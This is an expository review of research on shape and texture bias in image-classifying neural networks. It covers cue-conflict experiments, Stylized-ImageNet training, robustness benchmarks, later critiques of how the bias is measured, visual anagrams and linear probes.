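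The experimenters gave observers neutral instructions to click on the category they saw in the picture, and told them, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". Otherwise the procedure followed the laboratory's earlier distortion experiments.

The study collected 48,560 answers from 97 observers across nine experiments. Only ten of them took part in the main cue-conflict experiment, though each saw all 1,280 images. Two other groups of ten saw the same images with different instructions, and the rest took part in simpler tests or another control.

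### Shape bias

An answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one or the other:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in a much deeper network and a very compact one. They also found it in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, so the preference is not limited to ImageNet.

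The formula leaves out the many answers that matched neither category. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) gave the original images to a ResNet-50, and 34.2% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Roughly 14% matched the shape and 52% the texture.

People also gave many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. *Beyond accuracy* reports that the ten observers chose the shape's category on 62% to 86% of the images, with an average of about 78%. Since 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue were shape answers, about a fifth of all their answers must have matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, which is not surprising, since a program made them from randomly chosen sources.

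Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people chose the shape only because they assumed the experimenters wanted it. They told one group to ignore texture and another to ignore shape. The first group answered almost exactly as people had with neutral instructions. The second group still showed a substantial shape bias, which suggests that people find it hard to disregard shape even when they try.

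Another control experiment filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, but the networks' bias toward texture was weaker. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly. The result still shows that a network's shape bias depends on how the images are made.

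### Training on stylised photographs

If networks use texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet, making texture useless for classification should force them to learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur's contours mostly survive, but unrelated brushstrokes might replace the texture of its fur.

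The method they used for the cue-conflict images would have taken too long for more than a million photographs. They used a faster one, AdaIN, which changes the average and the spread of each filter's responses. If a filter's response at some position of the photograph is *x*, the new response is

*x*′ = *σ*ₚ (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *μ*ₚ,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses to the photograph, and *μ*ₚ and *σ*ₚ are those for the painting. Another network then turns the new responses back into an image. Using different methods for training and testing also meant that the results didn't depend on the quirks of either one.

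After training on the stylised photographs, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Its architecture was unchanged, so a standard CNN can classify mainly by shape if it is trained on images where shape is the more useful cue.

They also trained and tested networks on both collections in every combination. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on ImageNet |
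|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 almost completely failed on stylised images, but the one trained on stylised images did well on ordinary photographs, with an accuracy of 82.6%, slightly higher than on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues began the stylised training with a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. Some of the 82.6% may therefore come from what the network learned before it processed any stylised image, which weakens the evidence that shape transfers better than texture.

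BagNets did much worse on the stylised collection, and the smaller their patches, the more accuracy they lost. This confirms that stylisation removes most of the useful local information. Some remains, since the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which are large enough to contain short pieces of contour, still reached 48.9%, while guessing would give 0.5%.

### Accuracy, object detection and distortion

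Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on both collections together, and then trained a copy of it, which they call "Shape-ResNet", further on ImageNet alone. They compared all their ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs, object detection and distorted images.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (top-1) | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
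| Stylised only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

In object detection, a system must name each object and draw a box around it. The score is mean average precision on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection, where 100 is perfect. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs. The measure compares a network's errors with AlexNet's, which count as 100.

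Shape-ResNet was 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet. That gain might come from longer training, because Shape-ResNet started from a network already trained on ImageNet and was then trained for 45 passes over the combined collection and 60 more over ImageNet. Its gain in object detection was larger, at 4.4 points, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to shape, since a box has to fit an object's outline. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had by far the strongest shape bias, did no better at detection than the ordinary network.

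The stylised network did better on most of the laboratory's own distortions, including noise, low contrast and the eidolon warping. On several of them it did nearly as well as people, although it had not been trained on any of them. It did worse on most kinds of blur. On ImageNet-C, its error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for out-of-focus images, from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur, and slightly for motion blur, but fell a little for frosted-glass blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, so the network may have learned to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. The network also made more errors on brightened and heavily compressed images.

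### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks with a higher shape bias are inherently more robust. They argued that rain, snow and noise easily disrupt texture, while an object's shape stays relatively stable, and that this might also explain why people are so robust. But stylised training also exposes the network to a wide variety of surfaces, colours and brushstrokes. This deliberate variation of the training images, called data augmentation, could make a network more robust whether or not it relies on shape.

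The results in the table above raise doubts about the role of shape. *Beyond accuracy* lists shape biases of 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4% for ResNet-50s with different amounts of stylised training, but does not match them to the networks. The highest must belong to the network trained only on stylised images, and Wolff and Wolff measured 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That leaves 20.5% and 34.7% for the two networks trained on both collections. So the network with the lowest corruption error had a shape bias of at most 34.7%, and one of the two networks that improved at object detection had a slightly weaker shape bias than the ordinary network.

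This comparison is slightly biased against reliance on shape. The network trained only on stylised images was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs, which raises its errors on damaged ones too. Its corruption error was still almost the same as the ordinary network's, so it lost less accuracy to the damage. A better test would compare networks that are equally accurate on clean photographs.

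Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues ran such a test in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), using 20 ImageNet classes and networks that all scored about 87% on clean photographs. To separate shape from style, they trained networks on edge maps, black-and-white images that show contours and no texture. They made other training sets by applying the styles of paintings to the edge maps, and by blending these stylised edges half and half with the original photographs. They then trained every network except the ordinary one further, on data that included ordinary photographs.

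The experiments measured accuracy on the 15 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C and counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture in 100 cue-conflict images. The shape biases in the table are calculated from those counts.

| First stage of training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
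| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, with stylised photographs added later | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but made the network slightly less accurate on damaged images. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy on damaged images but the smallest increase in shape bias. All four networks whose training included painted styles were more robust than the two without them.

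Mummadi and colleagues measured shape bias by counting shape answers instead of using the usual formula. By their count, the edge-map network relies more on shape than the network trained on stylised photographs. The usual formula reverses that order because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. Their main finding holds under both measures, since the edge-map network was much more biased towards shape than the ordinary network but no more robust.

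A hundred images is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in other networks. Training a ResNet-50 on edge maps raised its shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400 but lowered its accuracy on damaged images from 58.0% to 52.2%. On 200 ImageNet classes, adding edge maps to stylised training raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on damaged images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

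Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as data augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. They think the best augmented images vary a lot in appearance but stay close to natural photographs. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

The experiment with edge maps refutes the claim that more shape bias always brings more robustness, but shape could still help. Edge maps look very different from photographs, and training on them may reduce robustness enough to cancel out a benefit from shape.

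### Comparing many ways of training

Finding out how well shape bias predicts robustness requires a larger collection of networks, although a few can disprove a general rule. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They argue that some earlier correlations may have arisen because researchers compared different architectures, or looked at only one kind of training or one benchmark.

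They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, damaged or naturally difficult images, images in other media such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They compared the scores with shape bias using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

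The most consistent result was a strong negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The networks that relied most on shape, as people do, tended to be the least accurate. Texture may be a good cue for classifying ImageNet images, as the BagNet results suggest.

The other results depended on whether a network had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training images. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) had already found that this training makes networks more shape-biased. Among the adversarially trained networks, performance rose with shape bias up to a point and then fell. The networks that did best on adversarial examples and changes of medium had a shape bias of about 50%. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on changes of medium, and the correlation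 was moderate.

Even that correlation partly reflects a similarity between the tests. One of the benchmarks for changes of medium consists of stylised photographs, which resemble the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, so a network that has learned to ignore painted textures will do well on both.

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how much accuracy each network kept when only the coarse detail of an image remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy on average, while the network trained on stylised photographs kept only 56%, despite its much higher shape bias. This fits its poor results on blurred images, which also lack fine detail. A network can therefore rely on an object's contours without relying on the coarse structure of the image, since a contour can be a thin, sharp line.

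Reliance on fine detail predicted performance better than shape bias did. Networks that could classify some images from fine detail alone tended to do better on everything except adversarial examples, though the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point. This is surprising, because people can hardly recognise anything in images that contain only fine detail. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the benchmarks may share shortcuts hidden in the fine detail, although they think this unlikely because the collections are so different.

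They conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises. A bias might still help in combination with others, and correlations can't establish causation. All their adversarially trained networks came from one training recipe, so the pattern among them may not hold more widely.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained 39 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with a different kind of augmentation, and tested them on 17 sets of altered images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on the five sets that changed an image's style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but worse on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage. Darkening the photographs helped most overall, although it has no obvious connection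 with shape. Because they trained only one network per augmentation, small differences may be due to chance.

Methods for reducing texture bias can give quite different results from one training run to the next. *BiasBed* (2022) therefore compared several of them using significance tests and found that some had no significant effect on texture bias.

Researchers still disagree about the benefits of shape bias. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) presents it as a way to make networks more robust to image damage, while *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites the comparison of 48 networks as evidence that several explanations of this kind fail. Researchers also dispute how to measure shape bias. Both *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) challenge conclusions drawn from cue-conflict images.

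## Later tests of what networks rely on

Shape bias measures a network's preference between cues when shape and texture indicate different classes. It does not measure reliance, the accuracy a network loses when a cue is removed. Preference and reliance can differ a lot because a photograph often contains more evidence than a network needs to classify it.

Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class. In every photograph, the object's shape contributes 2 units to the right class, its texture contributes 3, and no wrong class gets more than 1. On a cue-conflict image, texture always outweighs shape, 3 to 2, so the network's shape bias is 0%. But removing the texture from ordinary photographs would not lower its accuracy, because the 2 units from shape would still be enough for the right answer.

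A network can also have a high shape bias and still depend on texture, because shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose the best wrong class always has 4 units of evidence. Texture adds 2 units to the class it matches, and shape adds 5 in one image out of ten and 3 in the rest. On cue-conflict images, the network picks the shape class a tenth of the time and an unrelated class otherwise. It never picks the texture class, so its shape bias is 100%. Yet without texture, it would misclassify nine photographs out of ten.

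### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues base their argument in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* on this distinction. They also raise three objections to the original experiment.

One problem is that style transfer copies colours and short pieces of contour along with the texture, so a boat repainted from a picture of chairs contains bits of chair. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to those bits rather than to the texture.

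Another objection is that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A CNN that averages evidence over all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class. In the 2019 study's own control, the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the texture filled only an object's silhouette, which supports this objection. But networks can also classify by texture when it doesn't cover the background. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) recounts an earlier experiment in which networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its surface.

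The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. This can't explain why the networks chose texture. Burgert and colleagues' experiment used written names instead of icons, but its images had no conflicting cues, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered.

### Removing one cue at a time

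To measure what networks rely on, Burgert and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They altered each photograph in four ways. They cut it into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. Finally, they converted the photograph to greyscale to suppress colour.

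Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. As in the earlier laboratory experiments, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. People could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, though taking the most probable category as its answer produced nearly the same pattern.

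The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
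| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% on images whose local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

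With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images instead of 28%, so its sensitivity to shuffling doesn't come from convolutions alone. The researchers suggest stronger regularisation, more varied augmentation and longer training as likely reasons. EfficientNet remained as fragile as the basic ResNet-50, so a good recipe isn't always enough. The vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, which counts against the idea that transformers are naturally more shape-oriented. CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, came closest to people.

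Some of the modern networks were trained with augmentations such as Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have given those networks an unfair advantage on shuffled images.

### How much each method removes

Ranking cues by these losses makes sense only if each method removes about the same share of its cue. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained in 800 ImageNet images, on a scale where the original image scores 1. With almost the same settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6×6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. So the ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half the measured texture was gone, and nearly three quarters when more than four fifths of the measured shape was gone. Because the shuffle removed a larger share of its cue, these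 losses don't establish which cue matters more.

Stronger smoothing removes more texture but also damages shape. A simple box blur reduced the texture score to 0.19 and the shape score to 0.36. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no method can completely remove one cue without affecting the others.

Shuffling also breaks up local patterns of every kind. The shuffled images got a perfect texture score, but the two measures behind that score record how much fine detail an image contains, not whether its patterns are intact. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 6×6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide. A randomly placed 33-pixel window falls entirely within one piece only about 2% of the time, compared with more than 40% for the 3×3 grid. If a BagNet classified these images from 33-pixel patches, nearly every patch would therefore contain a seam. Fine shuffling should hurt this network badly,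 even though it uses no overall shape.

Comparing different observers on the same damaged images is safer. When the filter smoothed away texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 20%. Even by this measure, the network depended on texture far more than people did. Shuffling the nine large pieces reduced people's accuracy by only 3.5%, probably because one piece can hold a whole face or wheel. The 3×3 test therefore provides little evidence of how people use global shape when they have to.

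Burgert and colleagues used the same method to compare networks trained on different kinds of images. They trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on undamaged images. Shuffling lowered scores most on ordinary photographs, and smoothing texture lowered them most on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour substantially lowered the scores of most of the medical classifiers (one of the five collections was already grey). Farmland and housing estates look like textures from above, so a network that relies on texture to recognise them may be using the intended solution. In medicine, interpreting stains and skin lesions often requires colour.

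### Whether local shape is another name for texture

Geirhos and colleagues' 2019 definition of texture includes a wall of bottles but not a single bottle. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. Fur is texture and the outline of a cat is shape under both definitions.

The 2019 experiment and the test by Burgert and colleagues can classify the same reliance on object parts differently. A network might detect the necks of bottles wherever they occur and ignore how they are arranged. It would answer "bottle" for an elephant painted with a wall of bottles, which the 2019 experiment would count as a texture answer. But if Burgert and colleagues shuffled a photograph of a bottle finely enough to cut through the neck, the network would fail, and they would count that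 as reliance on local shape.

Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from differences in terminology. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* had already distinguished local contour features, which networks clearly use, from global shape, which they seemed not to use at all. On that account, "local shape" and the 2019 study's "texture" both include small patterns that a network can recognise without using information about how they fit together.

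The definitions still differ in substance. If the ResNet-50 had relied mainly on fine surface patterns such as fur, smoothing them should have eliminated most of its accuracy, but it didn't. Smoothing a cat's fur in a photograph leaves its eyes and ears visible, and the network could still use those.

### What a ratio hides

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues criticise both cue-conflict images and the way researchers score them. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, though the second recognises both cues ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

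Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. As researchers reduced ResNets from 32 bits to 2, ImageNet accuracy fell, and responses to shape and texture, measured separately, both declined. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images still rose, so the damaged networks appeared to see more like people.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compares five networks with people on unshaded conflict images made from three-dimensional models. The networks got the shape right in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people got the shape right in 87% and the texture in 56%. Shape makes up a similar share of the two scores combined, 56% for the networks and 61% for people, so this ratio hides how much better people did on both cues. The people's share doesn't measure a preference, because the experimenters told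 them which cue to use, so the study is better suited to comparing abilities than biases.

Results also depend on which labels the scoring allows. Suppose a network's three most probable labels for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", the answer becomes "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising a cue that wasn't its first choice. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs, on average, identified the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all labels were allowed. With the restricted set, these rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from those averages, shape bias (the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers) is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

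A network's shape bias depends on which answers it can choose from. This doesn't invalidate the restricted score. People in the 2019 experiment also had to choose from 16 categories, so restricting the networks made the comparison more equal.

### Textures that people could not name

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture in pictures from the old benchmark and from a new one of their own. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

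*κ* = (*A* − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ),

where *A* is how often pairs of people gave the same answer and *A*ₑ is how often they would by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

This casts doubt on the human results in the 2019 comparison. People who can't tell that a pattern comes from a picture of clocks can't use it to choose "clock", even if they generally give texture a lot of weight. The same problem may explain why the group that Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still favored it, though shape may also be hard to disregard.

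Networks, however, identified the textures more often than the shapes, so unrecognisable textures can't explain their preference, but an imbalance between the cues could. Style transfer has no setting that makes shape and texture equally strong. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a keyboard painted with elephant skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard.

They also tested whether style transfer separates the cues cleanly, by comparing the classes networks recognised in the cue-conflict images with those they recognised in silhouettes and edge drawings. Success with the "shape" cue correlated mostly with success on edge drawings and not with success on silhouettes, so this cue may test the recognition of contours more than of whole outlines. Success with the supposed texture cue also correlated to some extent with recognition of shape.

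### A benchmark without conflict

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that shows one cue at a time. People recognise ten of its classes mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, from which the researchers isolated the relevant cue. They define texture as a pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes, and shape as a geometric structure that does not repeat, whether the outline or a part. Human agreement was much higher than before, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

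The scoring uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label comes in position *r*ᵢ for image *i*, that image scores 1/*r*ᵢ. Sensitivity to a cue is the average over its *N* images:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ.

First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01, whereas ordinary accuracy would treat second and hundredth place alike. Shape preference is sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Reporting the sensitivities alongside the ratio distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither.

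An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The benchmark measures how well a network recognises a cue in isolation, which differs from both its preference when cues conflict and its reliance on each cue in an ordinary photograph. The 0.49 therefore does not show that the network uses shape and texture equally in photographs. The result also depends on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues chose classes in which either shape or texture was the most distinctive feature, and they measured the two cues on different objects, so harder shapes or easier textures would change the result.

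The evidence that REFINED-BIAS is a better benchmark than the cue-conflict images comes partly from 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. For instance, its makers expected networks trained on stylised images to prefer shape more than the baseline did, and expected adversarial training to make no difference. Results on REFINED-BIAS matched these expectations, while the cue-conflict images showed no significant effect of the shape-focused training and a strong effect of adversarial training. But other researchers had reported that adversarial training does make networks more shape-biased, so matching the makers' expectation is weak support for the benchmark. In addition, only three networks represented the shape-focused training.

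ResNet-50s with a stronger texture bias on the cue-conflict images were more accurate on ImageNet, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found. But when Kim and colleagues kept the training method the same and varied the architecture, networks with a stronger shape bias were more accurate. On REFINED-BIAS, a stronger shape bias went with higher accuracy in both comparisons, and so did higher sensitivity to shape or to texture, measured separately. More accurate networks may be better at recognising both cues, which a ratio of one cue to the other can't show.

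### Visual anagrams

None of these tests requires a network to combine an object's parts. Baker and Elder (2022) came closer in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which keeps most of the local contour but disrupts the overall shape. As the title indicates, the networks were not sensitive to the arrangement in the way people are. The method works poorly on symmetrical shapes because flipping half of one changes nothing.

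In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested vision models on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. Each time, the program estimates what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranges the picture's pieces and estimates what to remove to make that version look more like an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first, and uses the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the same pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

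Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only counts local features gets almost the same evidence from each and should give them the same label. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly, and a network can't raise it merely by ignoring texture. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1/81 of the pairs, or 1.2%.

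Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size trained to match images with text (SigLIP) scored 77.8%. The two had almost equal ImageNet accuracies, at 76.4% and 75.0%. DINOv2, a family of self-supervised transformers, also scored well, and the best networks scored nearly as high as people. BagNets scored near chance, which suggests that networks can't solve the task by inspecting the seams between pieces.

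Training on stylised photographs, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias but did little to raise the Configural Shape Score. A network can therefore learn to disregard texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. Across all the networks, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

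Doshi and colleagues tested how DINOv2 solved the anagrams by restricting which parts of the image could exchange information. The network splits an image into a 16×16 grid of patches, and they applied the restriction to one layer at a time. When patches could receive information only from neighbours one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. The same restriction had less effect on the transformer trained on labels. When patches could receive information only from more distant ones, DINOv2's score hardly changed. These results are stronger evidence than the score alone because they link DINOv2's success to combining distant parts of the image.

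The pictures imitate paintings in black on grey, so a network might score low because it handles paintings badly, even if it can recognise the wolf in a photograph from the arrangement of its pieces. But a network that gets both pictures of a pair right must be using more than the pieces alone.

### Silhouettes filled with crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface such as fur, or were filled with many small copies of an object, which hid its usual outline.

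No network matched people's pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available, as Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported. Networks trained on images with text were more like people on the whole, but according to dpa-AFX they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone.

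In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named what each outline showed, but most networks failed and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes.

The plain silhouettes test what a network can do without surface detail. The crosses add a competing cue, because a grid of small marks could suggest the ImageNet labels "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". They therefore test which cue a network prefers, as the 2019 images did, but without some of those images' faults. Simple crosses contain no stray pieces of another animal, and they stay inside the outline instead of covering the background. The news reports give no accuracies, so it is unclear how large the gap is or how many of the more than 200 networks resisted the crosses.

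### What is left of the 2019 claim

CNNs are not *inherently* biased towards texture, and the 2019 study had already provided evidence of this. Geirhos and colleagues shifted a ResNet-50's preference from texture to shape by changing its training images, and their title referred only to networks trained on ImageNet. The suppression experiments showed that less drastic changes in training also alter what a ResNet-50 relies on.

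An ordinary ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy after the images were smoothed. Although the filter left about half of the measured texture in place, this result is good evidence against a popular reading of the study, that such networks recognise a cat by its fur and would fail without it. The network could evidently use something else, most likely the contours of parts.

The preference for texture over shape remains. In the crosses experiment, a surface pattern still overrode the outline in most networks. Burgert and colleagues measured what happens when a cue is missing, so their results can't show which cue wins when two are present. The strength of the preference depends on the images and the permitted answers, so a figure such as 22% for ResNet-50 applies to one test and isn't a general property of the network. The 95.9% for people is even less reliable, because many of the textures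 were hard for them to identify.

The best-supported part of the texture hypothesis is that networks trained only on ImageNet labels rely much less than people do on overall shape, meaning how an object's parts are arranged. The anagrams support this claim, and because both pictures contain the same pieces, the result does not depend on the disputed distinction between texture and local shape. But some networks trained with captions or without labels solved most of the anagrams, so not all networks share this weakness.

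## Whether the intended features are missing or unused

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may have no usable information about the cat's shape, or it may have that information and give it too little weight. The label is the same in both cases, so scoring only the network's answers can't distinguish them. Missing information is a problem with the network's representation, which is the set of numbers it computes from the image before producing a label. If the information is present but outweighed, only the final decision needs fixing, and a small correction might be enough.

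### Linear probes

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. In most classifiers, the last layer multiplies the activations it receives by weights and adds up the results to get a score for each class. A linear probe is a similar layer that researchers attach to some point in a trained network. If *h* is the list of activations at that point, the probe's score for answer *k* is

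*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ.

The researchers train only the probe's weights *w*ₖ and constants *b*ₖ, and leave the network unchanged. They can train the probe to answer a different question from the one the network was trained on. For example, a probe can test whether a network trained to name animals also encodes the colour of the background.

If the probe does well on new images, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the feature. A low score is harder to interpret, because the activations may encode the feature in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

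A high probe score doesn't prove that the network learned the feature in training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed untrained networks using pictures of a large letter made from small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy each, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Filters with random weights preserve a lot of the image, so a trained network's score is more informative when compared with an untrained network's.

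### Shape inside texture-biased networks

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, probed two ImageNet-trained networks with the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. They trained one set of probes to classify shape and another to classify texture. The table compares the accuracy of the probes, attached just after the convolutional layers, with that of the networks' own answers. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

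| Network | Shape, by probe | Texture, by probe | Shape, network's answer | Texture, network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

AlexNet chose the texture more often than the shape, yet a probe trained on its convolutional layers identified the shape more accurately than the texture. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they trained on cue-conflict images labeled with the correct shape or texture, while the networks had trained only on photographs. It also uses the highest score each probe reached during training.

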